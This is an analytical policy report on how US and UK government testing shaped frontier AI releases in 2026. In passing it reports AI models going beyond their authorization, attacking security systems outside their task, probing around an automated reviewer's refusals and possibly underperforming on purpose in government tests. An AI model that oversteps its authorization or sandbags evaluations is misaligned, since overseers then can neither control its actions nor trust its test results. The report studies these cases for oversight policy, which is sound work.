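Anthropic published a longer list of promises. When a new model materially advances capabilities that matter for national security, the company will give government evaluators expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will also tell the government about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, and provide computing power for government tests. These promises could make later tests more thorough, but Anthropic did not promise to wait for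 the results before launching a model.

The company and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. On 12 June, officials used the words "national security threat" and the company had to guess what they meant. If both sides had already accepted such a scale, they could have argued about a score instead.

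### What officials did not explain

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and what the company had to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

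Partial answers came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

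The timing raises doubts about how much evaluation the government could have done. Amazon called officials on Thursday evening, and by 1 p.m. on Friday the government was demanding that Anthropic take the models down. If the government evaluated the jailbreak in between, it had less than a day. If Kessler meant the testing before the launch, officials had apparently seen those results and let the launch go ahead. A US official told Axios only that the government ran its own tests once it became clear the issue needed attention.

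Officials also did not explain the standard for the models' return. They did not publish what CAISI and the NSA found wrong with the first repair, or how they chose the organisations that got Mythos 5 back early. "No one knows how these companies are picked," John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. Many of the organisations already belonged to Anthropic's programme for defenders, which suggests officials worked largely from the company's list.

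### GPT-5.6 and the thirteen-day preview

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready while Anthropic's models were still offline. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to give the model only to a few approved partners before any wider release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

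A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. According to TechSpot, the administration also believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

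The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced three models, of which Sol was the most powerful, and said the company was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI says only that it told the government which partners were taking part, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each by name.

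OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in Sol. In the company's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the parts of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the critical level for hacking in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI said the preview would show whether its safeguards restrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work. Twenty vetted organisations can probably show whether normal work is still possible, because they will soon notice if the filters keep blocking ordinary coding. They reveal much less about misuse, since the people most likely to attempt it were not invited. OpenAI relied on hired testers to assess misuse, and they continued to attack the model during the preview.

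CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light", and on 9 July OpenAI released all three models to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

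Altman's remark is the best evidence that the tests changed anything, but it is weak. He named none of the changes, which could have ranged from a rebuilt filter to new wording in the terms of use. He also had reason to be polite about officials who had just stopped objecting to his product. Anthropic's case is more useful because the company described the classifier it built, how well it works and its drawbacks for users.

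The preview almost certainly delayed the general release. Altman told employees in a memo that he hoped for a full release a "couple of weeks later", so the company had apparently been ready to launch around 26 June and lost up to 13 days. The government may have caused slightly less of that delay, because OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use such a capable model. But neither Altman's memo nor the company's announcement suggests that OpenAI would have chosen to start with 20 customers.

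Officials asked for the preview before CAISI had finished testing, because of what the White House had already seen of the model's capabilities. The release was therefore delayed while officials waited for the results. Good results presumably helped to end the delay, which bad ones might have prolonged, but the published accounts do not say what CAISI found.

The White House denied that it had approved anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. This was legally correct in OpenAI's case, because nobody had issued an order against the company. But a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Given both statements,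 a company could reasonably decide to ask for permission before a release.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

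The main legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when Claude answers a question from a person in Paris. Export rules cover "technology", and giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fit that category quite well. But the weights stay on the company's servers, and users see only the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

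The department could reply that access is equivalent to release, because rivals can copy part of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice, called distillation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another argument, that answers which help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology. He considers the legal framework plausible but says it is far from clear that remote use is an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

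The Harvard essay also points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but his order applied to the citizens of every foreign country. The letter also didn't specify which military-intelligence uses Fable or Mythos made possible. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

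The government can put a lot of pressure on a developer even when its order has a weak legal basis and a court might eventually overturn it. Anthropic was losing business every day that its best models were offline, and a court might have taken months to rule. Anthropic could get the models back online faster by satisfying officials. Any other developer with a new model on sale would face the same choice.

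### Arbitrariness and the cost of waiting

Critics suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. The Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the department had been right to cut ties. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the order partly to personality clashes and called it a hastily used "blunt instrument".

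The request to OpenAI less than two weeks later counts against the idea that officials acted against Anthropic only out of a grudge, because they had no such quarrel with OpenAI. They still treated the two companies very differently, giving Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw a product already on sale, whereas OpenAI negotiated a preview in advance. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a more convincing explanation. It describes the order as a disputed safety intervention made with the wrong legal tool, and says officials probably targeted foreigners because export control was the only tool immediately available.

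On the day of the order, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to everyone. That warning is close to accurate, since UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

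The people who lost access included the cybersecurity defenders the government most wanted to help. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives told Lutnick and the National Cyber Director that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, said the order also angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

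The government argues that a few weeks without a model do less harm than a serious attack carried out with it. An official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos needed to go through the administration so that it could make sure its own national-security systems were secure enough. The staged return of Mythos 5 fits this reasoning, because organisations that defend critical infrastructure got access a few days before others. But the sudden shutdown is inconsistent with it, because those same organisations lost the model for two weeks.

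### Whether OpenAI would have waited without the order

In Anthropic's case, a legal order prompted by a private company's finding interrupted the release. Voluntary testing before the launch had not stopped it. On the morning of 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the company did not. It cut off its users within five hours of receiving the order. The finding had not changed during the day, so Anthropic acted because of the order.

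This does not prove that companies ignore every voluntary request. Pulling a product from hundreds of millions of customers in 90 minutes, for a reason nobody will specify, is much more to ask than delaying a launch by two weeks. A company that refused the first request might well agree to the second.

OpenAI did agree to the second intervention, which affected GPT-5.6, and some evidence suggests it did so willingly. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also wanted a say in the review process that officials were designing under the June executive order, so it may have wanted to stay on good terms with them. Nobody has published an order or a written threat addressed to OpenAI. If the company did cooperate willingly, GPT-5.6 shows that a voluntary review can move a release date when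 officials ask early and say roughly how long they need.

OpenAI may instead have agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, its main rival. A person familiar with the order against Anthropic told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Lutnick, who had signed that order, spoke to Altman two days before the preview, while the order was still in force. He reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval, though the only source is a brief account in Techopedia. Officials had already said that companies would have to go through them to release models as capable as Mythos, and they considered GPT-5.6 that capable.

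Kessler nearly confirmed this in July. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path. This is the threat of regulation in Segerson and Miceli's model, but the government had already carried it out once.

The order may also have reduced the number of customers OpenAI risked losing by waiting. Fable 5 was off the market until 1 July, so customers who wanted the most capable model could not switch to it while OpenAI ran its preview. OpenAI kept waiting from 1 July to 9 July, when customers could switch, which suggests that a rival's absence was not its main reason. The threat also remained after the order was lifted, because Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose it.

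The threat explains OpenAI's behaviour better than goodwill alone. The company said it disliked the arrangement but called it the "strongest path" to a broad release, which sounds like choosing the least bad option. Its earlier behaviour also supports this explanation. In April it had put GPT-5.5 on general sale, although the model did about as well as Mythos Preview in UK AISI's hacking tests, but by late June it was accepting a list of about 20 customers for GPT-5.6. However, GPT-5.6 was also more capable, and by then Trump had signed an order asking companies to cooperate, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the threat.

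Neither case involves a similar delay by a company that had no order against a competitor to worry about, which would be the strongest evidence for the voluntary reading. Developers also got mixed signals about whether cooperating would protect them from government intervention. Kessler presented the voluntary path as the way to avoid BIS's tools, but Anthropic says it had let the government test Fable 5, told officials the launch date and heard no objection. It received the order three days after the launch.

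## Releases the companies limited or cancelled by their own decision

In 2026, AI companies limited or cancelled three frontier model releases with no public sign that a government had asked them to. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In September, OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from most customers, and later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases are the best available guide to how often companies delay releases anyway, which readers need to know before attributing a delay to a government test. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already seen the government take Fable 5 off the market and had reason to fear a similar order. Only the decision on Mythos Preview was made before the company had reason to fear one.

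### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at hacking. The AI vendor WaveSpeed remarked that the system card, which usually accompanies a model's release, was published instead of the model. Anthropic also published a risk report and an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. Selected organisations got access to the model through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

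Anthropic is not known to have planned a date for a general release, so outsiders cannot say how long it postponed one. Nine weeks later it released a newer model, Fable 5, to the public, with extra safeguards that Anthropic says block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This suggests that in April the company had no safeguards it trusted enough to sell such a model to the public.

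UK AISI published its first results within a week of the April announcement, so it probably had the model by then. Anthropic has not described the restriction as a response to the institute's tests.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision about Astra is better documented because the company published both the threshold and the tests. "Critical" is the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

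Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so the company built another version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that took over the computer's command line when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

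OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. Some of the lost time was due to the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks. It has not said when it would otherwise have released Astra. On 3 September it gave a limited set of organisations access, and paying users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders.

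Government testers examined Astra beforehand. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman confirmed the Trump administration had reviewed the model and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." UK AISI also tested Astra, and OpenAI's system card has two sections on the institute's work, one on alignment and one on how easily monitors can catch the model misbehaving.

OpenAI explained the launch in two posts, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview* (2026), and mentions neither government in them. But a full 30-day review ending on 3 September would have begun on 4 August and overlapped with much of the delay. The company may have needed those weeks for its safeguards anyway, in which case the review did not delay the launch. Or it may have had to wait for the officials and used the time to improve the safeguards. The posts support the first explanation, but OpenAI would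 probably have written them the same way if the second were true.

### How a threshold becomes a condition of release

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework commits the company to stronger safeguards at that level but lets it release the model if it judges them good enough. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released the model on 3 September.

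Some of OpenAI's checks come long before launch. Its staff could not use Astra for their own work until it had passed an alignment evaluation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, a much more direct claim than either company has made about a government test. The early checks come while plans are still easy to change, whereas government testers usually see a model close to its launch.

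None of this gives a government finding a fixed role. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are OpenAI's own. The Critical threshold allows outside evidence, because it describes what a model can do without specifying who must run the test. UK AISI's Zero Energy exercise, in which a model breaks into a defended network, is directly relevant to the second condition, but OpenAI would decide whether the result met that condition.

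A framework can also run out of thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has no level above Critical, so when UK AISI finds that the next Astra is a better hacker than the last one, the finding can only persuade the company that its existing safeguards are no longer enough.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases the assessment partly on a comparison with Fable 5, a model already on sale that the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. The company reported that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. Relying on the earlier assessment is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in it carries over to the new one. A government finding about Fable 5 could also affect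 several later releases, while a finding about a weaker successor might affect none.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead built the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for improving safety, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose.

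The new condition closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team can be careful without losing the race only if it is far enough ahead. Anthropic can defend the condition by arguing that pausing alone would hand the market to less careful rivals. But the change weakens the effect of any test, whoever runs it. A government tester who found the safeguards inadequate could once have pointed to a public promise to stop. Anthropic can now accept the finding, reply that a rival is close behind, and continue without breaking its own policy.

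Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after the change, so it was still willing to give up sales for safety without the old pledge. But it was also ahead of its rivals then, since the next best model in UK AISI's simulated network attack was another of its own. OpenAI had caught up by 30 April. The April restriction is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival had an equally capable model.

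### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, which it had planned for October. It announced the decision in late September, a day before its annual developers' conference. The model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as Parks reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (2026). In other words, it sometimes did things that its users had not asked for or permitted.

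According to RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), OpenAI's own testing ended its plan to release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company set an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. OpenAI has not published the bar as a number, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test a month earlier.

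This is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety test stopping a launch, and the company ran the test itself. The cancellation did OpenAI limited harm, however, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days and was still the company's flagship. GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model in the same generation as the cancelled one, still went on sale, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol with it. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in mid-November, 17 to 47 days after the cancelled model was due, depending on its planned release date in October. A company with an ageing product and a strong competitor would have found the same decision much harder.

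Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears in these accounts of the cancellation. UK AISI may never have had access to the model, because the White House was asking companies that month to withhold new models from the institute.

### The November releases

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, four days after UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The company rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. It had not previously released a model rated High in AI self-improvement.

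Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it changed what both GPT-6.2 models would refuse after noticing that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before. OpenAI also narrowed access to the version of Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests. At launch, only customers separately approved under a scheme called Daybreak Red were to get it. A government test might lead to similar changes to safeguards and access, but OpenAI presents these as its own decisions.

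OpenAI included outside results. UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for hacking, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In this system, the developer decides which result to believe when outside testers disagree about whether a model is more dangerous than the last one. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, so only a finding of a large drop in ability could have changed the new model's level.

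Mowshowitz also suspects that the model did badly on purpose in some outside tests, including some of UK AISI's. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If he is right, a low score on a government test is a particularly bad reason to relax a safeguard.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, during the week covered in *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It kept the division it had made in June. Everyone could use Fable 5.2, which had improved cyber and biology safeguards, but anyone who wanted Mythos 5.2 had to apply through one of the company's verification programmes, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. TechRadar does not mention a government test, but one may have taken place, since a product story could easily leave it out and Anthropic had promised US evaluators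 early access after the dispute over Fable 5. Restricting access was exceptional in April, but by November it had become an ordinary part of how Anthropic sells its models.

### Whether government findings go uncredited

One explanation of these cases is that the companies' internal tests determine their decisions and government tests are redundant. OpenAI's own staff and experts found that Astra could break into a hardened browser, and OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. eWeek reported in September that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, so a British result was not a condition of that launch. When the government did affect a release, OpenAI said so in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and one might expect it to have done the same if officials had asked for something similar with the later models.

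The other explanation is that government findings influence the internal decision but nobody credits them. The GPT-5.6 release also supports this. OpenAI disclosed the request for a preview in the model's card, but the only public description of what the testing changed comes from Altman's remarks on television. According to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, he said that officials would find something and OpenAI would either agree to fix it or reply that the behaviour was a good one. The public might not have known of any changes if an interviewer had not asked him.

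The companies' silence is evidence against government influence, but not strong evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 50% chance that a government finding contributed to a decision. If the company would mention such a finding half the time, its silence lowers that chance to 33%. The chance would fall to 9% if the company would mention the finding nine times in ten, but only to 47% if it would do so one time in ten. OpenAI's behaviour over GPT-5.6 suggests that it is much more likely to disclose a formal request than a finding that led its engineers to change something.

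The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most suggestive link between government testing and a company's own decision. UK AISI had found that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes attacked software outside the scope of its task, and OpenAI very probably knew this by 3 September. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for failing to stay within scope. UK AISI may have persuaded OpenAI to look harder at this kind of failure.

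But the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to look, and before Astra's launch the company had built a test based on it. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Another test checked whether a model would try to get around an automated reviewer's refusal to permit an action, and Astra never did. With these tests, OpenAI could have caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra without help from the UK government.

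Based on the published evidence, internal tests are a more likely cause of all three decisions than government tests. The case for an uncredited government contribution is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra. The argument that government testing is redundant is much weaker for safeguards, where both companies have described fixing flaws that government testers found.

### The records that could settle it

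To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need the launch plan from before testing, the date each government finding reached the company, and the company's own test results on the same question as of that date. The obvious place to look for the reasons behind the decision would be the papers of the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee.

If GPT-6.1 Astra failed the tests that OpenAI was already using when it launched GPT-6 Astra, the company would have cancelled the release even without UK AISI's involvement. If it passed those tests but failed a new one that OpenAI had added after hearing from the institute, a government finding helped to stop a frontier model, even though the institute may never have tested that model. OpenAI could show which of these happened by publishing the name of the failed test, the date it was introduced and the model's score.

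## How much access testers got, and what they could publish

UK AISI's testing can delay a model's launch only if the institute gets access to the model beforehand. The number of models that government testers received before launch is therefore an upper limit on how many releases their testing could have changed.

### Early access in 2024 and 2025

UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024. All five models it reported on were already public, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, so the findings came too late to affect their launches. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to get round their safeguards.

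The institute had wanted earlier access to models. In April 2024, Politico's article *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to this. The government had said in February that such testing was under way, which could be true even if only one company was cooperating. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

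Access improved that year, and both governments tested OpenAI's o1 before its December launch, but complaints about testing time followed. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting only days with new models, and some had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The article was about OpenAI's testers in general, but a government institute with less than a week could have run only the automated tier of UK AISI's 2024 scheme, without the usual quality checks.

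OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which is a good answer for some tests. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November 2026. The 12 successful attacks on Zero Energy would have taken roughly 185 hours if run one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. But the institute cannot speed up expert red-teaming in the same way, because a specialist may need weeks to think of a new kind of attack.

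The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about when it was tested. Google released the model in March 2025. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that UK AISI and other outsiders had examined its models, including this one. That reply would be true even if UK AISI had first seen the model in April, too late to affect the launch.

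The British government could settle such disputes by saying which models it has, but it has declined to. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it has, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

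Ministers have disclosed more about access when the answer was flattering. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI was among only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Westminster Brief also records a statement to Parliament a month earlier that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models. This earlier claim is much weaker, because a company could engage with the institute by attending a meeting.

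### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

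A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it also scores zero, so these figures measure openness as much as conduct. They measure government access only indirectly, because a company could meet the commitment to internal and external testing before release by hiring private testers. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot check many voluntary promises than that companies break them.

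By its own count, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it published no list of them or their outcomes. Forty evaluations could mean 40 models tested once each, or eight models tested five times each. Some were of unreleased models, but NIST did not say how many. Without the number of different models CAISI tested before launch, outsiders can't calculate what share of frontier releases that was. UK AISI counts models instead of evaluations, so its total can't be compared with CAISI's.

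### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it, although comparable American organisations got access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

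The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. When it announced the model, the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, Enikos reported in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. By then the administration was approving the lists of organisations in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber-defence programmes, according to CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

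On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test the companies' new models, though neither company confirmed this.

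What is known of the institute's access to these and other models is as follows:

| Model | Release | UK AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | late 2025 | yes, according to the MP's question |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (limited) | yes, according to the government |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | yes, according to the government and Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 (limited) | no |
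| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | reportedly no |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (limited) | unclear; under test by 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | yes |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to MPs that it did not have Mythos 5.1, but said it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", such as GPT-6 Astra. It is reasonable to prioritize those models, but it is hard to know in advance which ones they will be. Mythos 5.1 also came from the line of models that had most alarmed both governments.

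Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the companies "to retain access". The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The 17-day gap that Cavanaugh and Camilleri reported roughly matches the time between Politico's story and the announcement. For Mythos 5.1, the wait was at least 41 days, unless the institute received the model earlier without announcing it.

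The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence that testers again have access to OpenAI's models before release. The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and the institute said it planned to test other companies' models later, The Straits Times reported.

### Who should test first

CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in government software, the government can reasonably want to fix them before more people get the model, even people it trusts. This reason is much stronger for a model like Mythos 5.1 than for one that is about to go on general sale anyway.

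Testing in sequence leaves the second tester less time. Under the June executive order, the US review can last up to 30 days and ends when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. If British tests could begin only then, they would have to fit between that date and the public launch. For GPT-5.6, that period was 13 days, which is long enough for UK AISI's automated tests and perhaps some of the partly manual ones, but not for several weeks of expert red-teaming.

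Losing the second tester altogether would do more harm. In the earlier invented example, one government test missed 10 of 50 flawed models. A second, equally accurate test would catch eight of those 10 if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Using both tests would also raise the number of sound models wrongly flagged from 95 to about 180 of 950. In practice, the second test would probably catch fewer than eight, because the two institutes have worked together and probably share some blind spots.

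Enikos says the companies had to choose between keeping models from UK AISI and displeasing the White House. Both had seen a Commerce Department order take Fable 5 offline three months earlier, and Britain had no comparable power. In 2025 the two countries had promised to deepen the partnership between their institutes and exchange staff (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*), but this did not protect UK AISI's access a year later. University of Surrey academics Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments.

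Britain still had better access than its neighbours. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Politico spoke to eight European cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was discussing the model with the company. The German agency had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised MPs

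In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commons business committee how they would respond to a warning from UK AISI or the British intelligence services. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would investigate immediately and could pause a model's deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

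These are unusually direct public statements that a British finding could stop a release. But Anthropic would decide what counts as convincing, and in June it was not convinced by American officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn. UK AISI also needs access to a model to gather that evidence, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 the month before. Both men added that their companies cannot always switch off a model running on someone else's computers.

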